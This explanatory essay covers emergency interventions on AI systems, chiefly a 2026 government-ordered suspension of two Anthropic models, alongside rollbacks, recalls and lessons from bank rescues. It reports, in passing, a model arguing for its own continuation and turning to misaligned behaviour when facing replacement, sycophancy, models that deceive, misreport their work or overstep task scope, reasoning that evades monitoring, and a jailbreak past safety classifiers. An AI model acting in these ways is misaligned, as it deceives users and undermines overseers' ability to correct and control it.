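# How rare emergency interventions on AI systems change future incentives

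## What emergency interventions are and how they shape later behaviour

An emergency intervention on an AI system is an unscheduled action that stops, limits or replaces a deployed system because somebody suspects a serious harm. The system's developer, a cloud company that hosts it, or a government may intervene. Public discussion in 2026 has mostly used the name "kill switch" and has dealt with how quickly a system can stop and who may give the order. But an intervention also changes what people expect to happen in the next emergency, and so affects what they do in the years when nothing goes wrong. Economists know this problem from banking, where a government that rescues a bank in one panic affects the risks that other banks take before the next.

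### Kinds of intervention

A suspension temporarily ends access to a model. Anthropic suspended its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 after a US government order. It lifted the suspension for Fable 5 after 19 days, according to the dates in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

A permanent shutdown is meant to end access for good, but it can usually be physically reversed. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early guide to incident response for AI developers, divides shutdown into four measures: removing the model from the market, cutting power to the hardware that runs it, decommissioning it (which can include destroying its data and equipment), and banning its return until an independent review approves. Only decommissioning is hard to undo. The ban is effectively a suspension, since it ends if the review approves the model's return.

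A rollback replaces the deployed version of a model with an earlier one, so users keep the service but lose the version they were using. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one day by day. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that caused it to flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. The company monitored the update for two days. Late on Sunday 27 April, staff changed the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

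A recall withdraws a released system until its maker corrects a defect, whether an authority orders the recall or the maker chooses it. The term is used loosely and overlaps with suspension. The EU's AI Act defines a recall, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, as any measure meant to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use, which is broad enough to cover most suspensions. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model", although it was announcing a suspension.

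Scheduled retirement differs from an emergency intervention, though users lose the model either way. Under Anthropic's public timetable, *Model deprecations*, customers get at least 60 days' notice and the name of a recommended replacement. For instance, on 23 November 2026 Anthropic told developers that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January 2027 and that they should move to Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic retires old models because of the cost of running many at once, and a retirement doesn't require anyone to suspect harm.

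Withholding a model before release is not an emergency intervention either. OpenAI considered holding back its GPT-4o update after some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but decided to launch it. If the company had waited, no user would have lost anything. Sobhan (2026) reported a partial case in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, in which OpenAI received a request to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The EU's term "withdrawal" is closely related, since it covers measures that keep a system already in the supply chain from reaching the market.

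### Who can act, and at what level

Shutting down a whole model is the bluntest option a developer has. O'Brien and colleagues listed four milder ones: blocking particular users, capping how often people can use the model, removing some of its capabilities, and forbidding some of its uses.

In *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers from the Georgetown research centre CSET, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) sort interventions by level, from chips and buildings up to software and communications. At each level they look for the "intervention owner", whoever has the technical control to carry out a shutdown, which may be a firm other than the developer. Each level has both narrow and broad measures. On the network, an owner can block a single internet address or cut the connections among many, and in the physical infrastructure, an owner can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre. They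 advise finding out where the incident comes from, picking the least disruptive measure that will halt it, and then finding the owner of that measure. Blocking an address or an account may be enough to stop a person misusing a commercial model, but an AI agent that has escaped its test environment without its operator's knowledge may call for several broader measures at once.

Cloud hosts have some independence even outside emergencies. According to Anthropic, Amazon sets its own retirement dates for Claude models on Bedrock, and Google does the same for the Claude service it manages, so a model can be retired on one platform and remain available on another.

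Governments mostly have to act through somebody else. The June 2026 order relied on export-control law, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called a plausible legal basis. The German broadcaster DW described a proposal in Congress to let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials could swiftly and lawfully cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. In two recent events, data centres that lost their connection to the grid kept running on backup power. If the firms involved would not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court.

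In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, said that cutting off an AI system locally is "probably technically trivial" but that doing so globally is almost impossible. O'Brien and colleagues thought restrictions were largely unenforceable for models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are public, because anyone may have a copy.

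The level of an intervention also determines who learns from it. When a developer blocks one account for misuse, the account holder learns from it and hardly anyone else notices. Taking a whole model offline also disrupts people who did nothing wrong and could not have prevented it, but who may still prepare for the next interruption.

### Direct effects and expectation effects

The direct effect of an intervention is the harm it stops, weighed against the disruption it causes while it lasts. Its expectation effect is what people do because they think it may happen again. The two can differ greatly in size. For example, an intervention prompted by a false alarm stops no harm, but it may lead thousands of companies to pay for a second supplier.

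An expectation effect can occur without a completed shutdown. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, advised organisations to plan for a shutdown that a future kill switch might cause. Any firm that follows this advice spends money now on an event that may never happen. Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) that AI companies were already building their own emergency brakes.

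Three groups may change their conduct, and they have different things to lose.

A shutdown takes away a service that users may have built into their work. O'Brien and colleagues warned that it can break customers' applications and drive those customers to a competitor, and that in some industries it could lead to deaths. They also pointed to two early shutdowns that went smoothly. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its language model Galactica after three days, before other products depended on either. Other products now depend on most widely used models. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that shutdowns also conflict with the stability researchers need to repeat one another's experiments.

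When an emergency intervention occurs, developers lose revenue and reputation, and a cautious developer may fall behind a rival that leaves its model running. Developers who expect an intervention may test more carefully before release, but they may also become slower to report faults. Vermeer thought the incentives work against using a kill switch even where one is easy to build.

Interventions can also affect the models themselves, which have no counterpart in the cases of banks and flood victims. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) describes fictional test scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario left it none, it turned to what the company called "concerning misaligned behaviors". Anthropic has since promised to keep the weights of every publicly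 released model for at least as long as the company exists, partly to make replacement less threatening. The prospect of replacement matters for safety because it can change what a model does, whether or not the model holds expectations the way a person does.

Four terms from the study of bank rescues describe how expectations can go wrong or serve a purpose. Moral hazard is taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. Credibility is how strongly others believe that a threat or promise will be carried out. Constructive ambiguity is deliberate vagueness about whether, when or how an authority will intervene. Stigma is the loss of standing that comes from being seen to need or undergo an intervention.

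### Why one rare event can move expectations so far

All of these effects depend on how likely people think the next intervention is. Interventions are rare, and Veldkamp (2019), in *Beliefs, Tail Risk, and Secular Stagnation*, explains that because data on rare events are scarce, estimates of their probability are uncertain and change a lot when one occurs. Her main case is the 2008 financial crisis. Firms concluded that a crisis was more likely than they had thought, and ten calm years afterwards did not reverse that belief, because ten calm years are also what one would expect to see if crises came twice a century. Kozlowski, Veldkamp and Venkateswaran, in *The Tail That Wags the Economy*, used an economic model based on this idea and found that a brief extreme event produced a lasting fall in economic activity.

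A small invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose two people each put the chance of a suspension in any given year at 5%. One is guessing from very little, while the other has a long record to rely on. Statisticians write such beliefs as Beta(*a*, *b*), which a reader can treat as a tally: *a* counts years with a suspension and *b* counts years without one. The tally can hold real years, or imaginary ones that stand for how sure the person feels. The best estimate of the yearly chance is the share of years with a suspension:

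$$\text{estimated chance} = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

The unsure person holds Beta(1, 19), or 1 year in 20, and the confident person holds Beta(10, 190), or 10 years in 200, so both put the yearly chance of a suspension at 5%. After a year with one suspension, each adds 1 to the first parameter, *a*. The unsure person's estimate rises to 2/21, about 9.5%, while the confident person's rises only to 11/201, about 5.5%.

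| Belief at the start | Estimate at the start | After a year with a suspension | After a quiet year instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 19) | 5% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| Beta(10, 190) | 5% | 5.5% | just under 5% |

The same event nearly doubles one estimate and barely changes the other. In the top row, a suspension adds four and a half points, while a quiet year subtracts only about a quarter of a point. After one suspension, it takes 19 quiet years in a row for either person's estimate to return to where it was.

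The difference can determine whether a firm prepares for another suspension. Suppose a suspension would cost a firm $1 million, and a backup supplier that prevents the whole loss costs $70,000 a year. At a 5% yearly chance of suspension, the expected loss is $50,000 a year, so the backup isn't worth buying. After a suspension, the unsure firm expects to lose about $95,000 a year and buys the backup, while the confident firm expects to lose about $55,000 a year and doesn't.

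The best evidence on whether real people behave like this comes from floods. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked flood insurance across the United States. The price of this insurance hardly changes after a flood, so a jump in purchases points to a change in belief. In flooded communities, the rise in coverage peaked at 9% (unrelated to the 9.5% above), then faded until it was no longer distinguishable from zero after nine years. Most of these communities had decades of flood records, so their residents could have been as steady as the confident person in the example, but they were not. Gallagher could not reproduce the pattern by simulating homeowners who used the full 50-year record. Simulated homeowners who forget old floods, or who know only the years they have lived in a place, fit it better.

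Communities that were not flooded but shared a television market with one that was also reacted, about one-third as strongly. If AI users react like homeowners, a suspension at one developer will unsettle some customers of other developers.

Petkov and Ortega (2025), in *Learning from experience*, found that the rise in insurance after one large storm vanished within three years inside the official flood zone but lasted outside it, where residents had presumably thought less about flooding. The tally explains why a surprise should change those residents' beliefs more. It doesn't explain why the rise faded so quickly inside the zone, since under the tally both kinds of belief take the same 19 quiet years to recover. In a laboratory experiment, *Dynamics in Risk Taking with a Low-Probability Hazard*, people on average weighed the disasters they had experienced much as the tally predicts, perhaps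 because a short experiment leaves little time to forget.

The record of government suspensions of leading AI models is so short that almost everyone's prior is closer to Beta(1, 19) than to Beta(10, 190), so large changes in expectation are reasonable. However, the tally assumes that the true yearly chance stays fixed. That is reasonable for floods, because one flood does not make another more likely. But a government that has suspended one model has found a legal route and learned how much the public will tolerate, which may make a second suspension more likely. The developer may also have fixed the fault, which would make a second suspension less likely. The 9.5% figure is right only for someone who learns nothing from the suspension except that it happened.

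## Emergency interventions on AI systems in 2025 and 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take two models offline three days after their release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first explicit US limit on the release of a leading AI model, so it provides most of the evidence available for predicting the next one. Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic. Officials gave their side in private letters, a congressional hearing and many anonymous briefings, and their account conflicts with Anthropic's at several points.

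### Before the order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and patching software flaws before attackers find them. Fable 5's main protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look like hacking. Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on such safeguards in the month before launch. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin.

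Testers from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms spent thousands of hours trying to get past these defences. According to Anthropic, none found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets round a model's safeguards and unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who claimed that the government had approved the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who made the weaker claim that the company had told officials about the release several times and they had not objected.

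Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Officials also distrusted the way Anthropic was sharing Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on the Washington Post, recounted that the government approved a list of 111 organisations for access and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. By the same account, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the jailbreak gave officials an opportunity to take a step that some of them already wanted.

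### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Just after the launch, Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, not only Anthropic's. Axios reported that at least five other companies had called officials by Friday morning.

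Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration started early in the day and spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time with a demand to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further explanation. The formal directive reached the company at 5:21 p.m. The programmer Simon Willison was running a script that queried Fable 5 once a minute. It got an answer at 9:57 p.m. and, at 9:59, an error message with advice to use Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

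Anthropic had just over four and a half hours between the order and the shutdown, and its customers had less. A scheduled retirement comes with at least 60 days' notice.

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. 凤凰网科技's *美商务部长警告信曝光* (2026), a Chinese news report on a copy that Bloomberg had obtained, supports the complaint, saying that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, did not explain why the limits were necessary. Reuters, which also saw a copy, reported that Lutnick did cite a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, but this tells a developer very little about what to fix.

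### Why an order about foreign nationals cut off everyone

The directive was an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (2026), its legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies, and a separate regulation, which lets the department require licences where a product might reach foreign military intelligence. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used its power under the Act before. The licence requirement would last until another letter changed it.

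Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even if that person is in the United States. This "deemed export" rule extended the ban to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California pointed out in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026) that it stopped British and Canadian employees from doing research. The order took effect immediately, violating it carried criminal penalties, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the only sure way to comply was to cut off everyone.

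Lutnick appears to have wanted the models taken offline altogether. A US official recalled in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, phoned Lutnick that night after realising the letter would have this effect, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the official is right, the wording about foreign nationals was a legal route to a general shutdown.

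Several lawyers doubted that the law extends that far. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. Export control experts told Reuters that the rules do not cover remote access, and customers use Fable 5 over the internet without receiving a copy of the model. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute LawAI, thought the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground", a harsher view than Rozenshtein's "plausible". Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the controls ended before any court ruled on them.

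### The government's case

Officials gave several reasons for the order, and a developer hoping to avoid the same treatment would draw a different lesson from each.

Some officials cited the model's power. One told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass Mythos's level, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. Another, in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. If power was the reason, even a very careful developer could face a similar order once its model was powerful enough.

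Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak.

The most prominent complaint was about Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote publicly that Amodei had called the jailbreak a minor risk and refused to fix it, and that the administration imposed the controls reluctantly. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official accused the company of not taking the request seriously. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix the fault or pause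 access, "this would have never happened". In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem. If Anthropic's conduct was the reason for the controls, a developer can avoid a similar order by cooperating early.

The suspension ended in a way that fits the complaint about conduct better than the worry about power, because Fable 5 came back with its underlying abilities intact after a new filter and a set of promises. But this isn't conclusive, since the few weeks that one official wanted for strengthening defences had also passed.

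Most of these claims come from unnamed officials, but Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, spoke on the record at a House hearing that S&P Global (2026) covered in July. He denied that the order was based on a phone call and said it came from the government's own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model. When asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body. No other department had to approve the letter, and none formally reviewed it.

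Outsiders have had little chance to check the evaluation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government had not even made the order public. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evidence. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether other models had the same capability, whether the department had first invited Anthropic to pause voluntarily, and what criteria it would use to restore access.

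### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic defended itself mainly by testing whether other models could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Less capable models could, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) cites a company source who said the vulnerabilities were old and already had patches. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new releases.

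More than 80 security specialists signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents, though Anthropic had given her the report.

The comparison is good evidence that what Fable 5 produced in Amazon's test was not dangerous. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because a skilled attacker who got past a strong model's safeguards might get more out of it than one test did. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the underlying model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic denies this. A published independent test of what the technique can unlock could settle this factual disagreement.

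### The terms of return

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cited, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model.

The eventual fix was much narrower. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes those requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, a drawback that Anthropic acknowledged and promised to reduce. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, the classifier detects one known technique without removing any ability from the model, so it does nothing about techniques that nobody has found yet.

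Accounts of the approval also conflict. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and made it go further. Both could be true, since safeguards can be strong in general and still fail against the technique in question.

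Access returned in stages, starting with Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick cleared it for more than 100 US institutions. The clearance included their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but did not mention Fable 5. This order makes sense because the government could vet every user of Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. Lutnick kept the right to change the approved list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

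On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own services. The cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to follow, and Glasswing partners outside the approved group were still waiting. Fable 5 returned 19 days after the shutdown, though Tom's Hardware counted 18 days and Axios 20, depending on the start and end points used.

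In the letter lifting the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. However, Fox Business reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

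Anthropic published four commitments of its own:

- **Early access.** Government testers will get models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, before broad release. Anthropic staff will work alongside them.
- **Information sharing.** Anthropic will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the safeguards it builds in response.
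- **Joint research.** It will set up dedicated teams and provide computing power for government research on AI security.
- **A common standard.** It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation. Separately, it is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

Anthropic says these mix new proposals with work it was already doing, so it is hard to tell how much the suspension changed. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a truce, with another shutdown still a risk to the company's plan to go public.

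At the July hearing, a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward, given that the scheme is voluntary. Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He was counting on an expectation effect among other developers.

### OpenAI's rollback of a flattering model

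OpenAI's rollback of its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 was a smaller intervention, and nobody ordered it. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. The update did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but none of the tests that decided the launch measured sycophancy. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It later promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when other results are good.

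OpenAI had decided for itself that its new version was worse than the old one, while Anthropic thought Fable 5 was safe and took it down under protest. The two events were still fairly similar for ordinary users. An older model was available in both cases, and the new one had been fully released for only about three days, so few people could have built much that depended on it. Neither case is much of a guide to suspending a model that businesses had relied on for a year, which would cause far more disruption.

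### OpenAI's restraint before release

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on Astra, an unreleased model, because after internal tests it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the safety rules it first published in 2023, a model at that level can, given the right tools, discover and exploit new security flaws in many well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the company expanded its testing, paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, and would slow development until it had the right safeguards. A White House official said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

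The release came on 3 September, less than five weeks later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level and listed the protections the company had added, including stricter isolation, encryption of the model's saved versions, and monitoring of everything the model does in internal use.

OpenAI had written the trigger for this slowdown well in advance, in a framework that also required safeguards before work could continue at full speed. The government had given Anthropic no comparable public rule in June. But OpenAI decided for itself when it had met its condition, and a condition written for one danger may not cover another. When it launched Astra, the company acknowledged that the model was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor. OpenAI said it was investigating.

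Later that month OpenAI went further and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor it had planned to launch in October. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that, in testing, the model was more deceptive than the previous version and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short on staying within the scope of its task and on telling users what work it had done. OpenAI chose to focus on making its next models safer.

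The cancellation followed incidents with models in testing. An OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal in June, and others breached the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI has also suspended tool-use training for its most capable models.

No customer was using either model when OpenAI acted, but the company still gave up a launch that was weeks away. A developer loses less by acting on a fault before release than after it, which is a strong argument for testing early.

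### Waymo's freeway pause and recalls

Self-driving cars come from an industry where recalls are routine, and a recalled car often stays on the road until the repair is ready. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, faced a government restriction and two recalls in November 2026.

Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. The state acted after several cars had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says there were no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, as it had done once earlier in the year. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026)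 reports that by 30 November Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which did not yet have a fix.

California restricted the cars only on freeways, where the problems had occurred. The order against Anthropic had no similar partial restriction, because a model that anyone can reach from anywhere has no obvious equivalent of a freeway. The closest thing was the new classifier, which took more than two weeks to negotiate.

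Waymo's customers and investors also have more evidence to judge by. In the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. People had also already seen one freeway pause in 2026. Waymo's customers and investors are therefore closer to the confident person in the earlier example, whose estimate barely changes after one more event. Users of leading AI models, by contrast, had never seen the US government force one offline before June.

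The table sets the cases side by side. OpenAI's two decisions about Astra are there for comparison, since they came before release.

| Case | Who acted, and whether by choice | Trigger | Notice | Duration | Conditions for return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic, under a US government order | A reported jailbreak, and fear of use by foreign military intelligence | 90 minutes by phone, by Anthropic's account; then an order with immediate effect | 19 days; about 14 for approved users of Mythos 5 | No criteria published in advance; in practice a new classifier and promises to the government, which may reimpose controls |
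| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI, by choice | Flattery of users after release | No formal notice | About a day to restore the old version | None set for the withdrawn update |
| Astra slowdown, August 2026 | OpenAI, by choice, under its own framework | Tests that could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities | Not needed, as the model had no outside users | Under five weeks, until release on 3 September | Safeguards that the framework requires |
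| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI, by choice | Failed tests of honesty and of staying within its task | Launch cancelled the month before | Permanent | None; OpenAI turned to later models |
| Waymo freeway rides, November 2026 | California, by order; Waymo extended the pause nationwide by choice | Cars entering a construction closure | Unclear | Continuing on 18 November | California's consent for its own freeways |
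| Waymo recalls, November 2026 | Waymo | Safety defects | Unclear | One still without a fix on 30 November | A fix for each defect |

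## What bank rescues and AI shutdowns have in common, and where they differ

The US government has ordered a leading AI model offline only once, but for two centuries central banks have been deciding whether to save troubled banks. Their record is useful for AI only if the two kinds of emergency work in similar ways.

### How a run can ruin a sound bank

A bank lets customers withdraw their deposits at any time, but it lends most of the money to people who will repay it slowly. Suppose a bank has 100 depositors who each put in $1. It holds $10 in cash and has made loans on which borrowers will eventually repay $100. The bank is solvent because it has $110 in assets and owes $100. But if it had to sell the loans immediately, it would get only $60 for them.

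If all 100 depositors come to withdraw on the same day, the bank can raise only enough to repay the first 70 in line, and the last 30 get nothing. A depositor who expects everyone else to run has a 70% chance of being paid if they join the queue at a random place, and no chance if they stay home. One who expects everyone else to stay calm loses nothing by waiting, so both calm and panic are self-fulfilling.

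A run can ruin this bank long before every depositor withdraws. Once its cash is gone, the bank gives up about 1.67 in future repayments for every 1 it raises. After 25 withdrawals it has sold a quarter of its loans, and repayments on the rest will just cover the remaining 75 depositors. From the 26th withdrawal on, depositors who wait will lose money.

Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, gave this problem a mathematical form. In their model, an investment of 1 returns *R*, which is more than 1, if it runs for two periods, but only 1 if someone interrupts it after the first. Some depositors will find that they need their money early, and nobody knows in advance who they are. The bank insures them by promising *r*₁, slightly more than 1, to anyone who withdraws early. If a fraction *f* of deposits leaves early, each patient depositor later receives

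$$V_2 = \frac{R\,(1 - r_1 f)}{1 - f}$$

or nothing, if the early withdrawals have used up the bank's assets. Suppose *R* is 1.5 and *r*₁ is 1.1. Waiting then pays better as long as less than about 73% of deposits leave early, and beyond that point it pays to run. A bank that promised only 1 would be safe from runs, but it would give depositors nothing that they couldn't get by holding the investment themselves. In this model a run can start for almost any reason that everyone can see, such as a bad earnings report or a run at another bank.

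Diamond and Dybvig compared several remedies for bank runs. A bank can announce that it will stop paying after a certain number of withdrawals. If the invented bank stops at 20, it can still pay everyone who waits, so nobody needs to hurry. But some people who need their money may not get it. Government deposit insurance also removes the reason to run. In the simplest version of the model, it costs nothing as long as people believe in it, because the run never happens.

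A lender of last resort, a central bank that lends to banks in a panic when nobody else will, can do much the same as deposit insurance. But Diamond and Dybvig thought it less credible than insurance when a bank's loans are risky. A lender that has to rescue every bank gives banks a reason to take more risk, but if it can refuse, depositors may run because they doubt it will help.

### The Bank of England refuses one firm and lends to the rest

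The Bank of England faced this choice in 1866. Overend Gurney was London's largest dealer in bills of exchange, written promises to pay a merchant later. In 1858 the Bank, then a private company, had restricted bill dealers' access to its loans so that they would hold larger reserves. Overend Gurney expanded into shipping, iron and railway loans, and lost heavily. *The demise of Overend Gurney* (Sowerbutts, Schneebalg and Hubert, 2016) reports that the firm was later found to have owed £4 million to £5 million more than it owned, on a balance sheet of about £20 million.

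Overend Gurney asked the Bank for help on 9 May. The Bank sent a committee to look at the firm's books, and one member called the firm "rotten". The Bank refused, and the firm stopped paying its creditors the next afternoon. Sowerbutts and colleagues give insolvency as the reason for the refusal. *Where It All Began* (Flandreau and Ugolini, 2011) cites an older history in which the Governor felt he could not help one firm without helping the many others in a similar position. A solvent firm could still hope for help in the next panic under the first explanation, but might be refused under the second.

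Panic spread through London on 11 May, and the Bank lent over £4 million in one day. Its cash reserves fell by 85% between 10 and 12 May. The chancellor, William Gladstone, allowed it to issue more banknotes than its gold reserves legally permitted, provided it charged at least 10% interest. The Bank never had to use this permission. In *Unto us a lender of last resort is born*, Lewis (2016) writes that the expectation that the Bank could and would lend was enough to stop the panic.

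Flandreau and Ugolini used the Bank's ledgers to compare its lending in May 1866 with May 1865, an ordinary month. The number of firms selling bills to the Bank rose from 269 to 372, and the average amount per firm rose from about £8,000 to about £27,000. The share of lending that went to banks and bill brokers rose from about 2% to 54%. One of the three largest sellers was the National Discount Company, a competitor of Overend Gurney that had turned down a chance to buy it in 1865. So the Bank let the insolvent firm fail and then supported its rivals, including the kind of dealer the Bank had tried for eight years to keep at a distance.

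The ledgers show that the Bank kept track of who was borrowing, though some historians had thought it neither knew nor cared. For each bill, clerks recorded both the firm that brought it in and the firm that had guaranteed payment, so the Bank could check its exposure to either. In *The crisis of 1866* (2014), the same two historians suggest that the Bank also watched how heavily firms were borrowing and threatened to exclude them from its lending.

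### Bagehot's rules and Goodhart's objection

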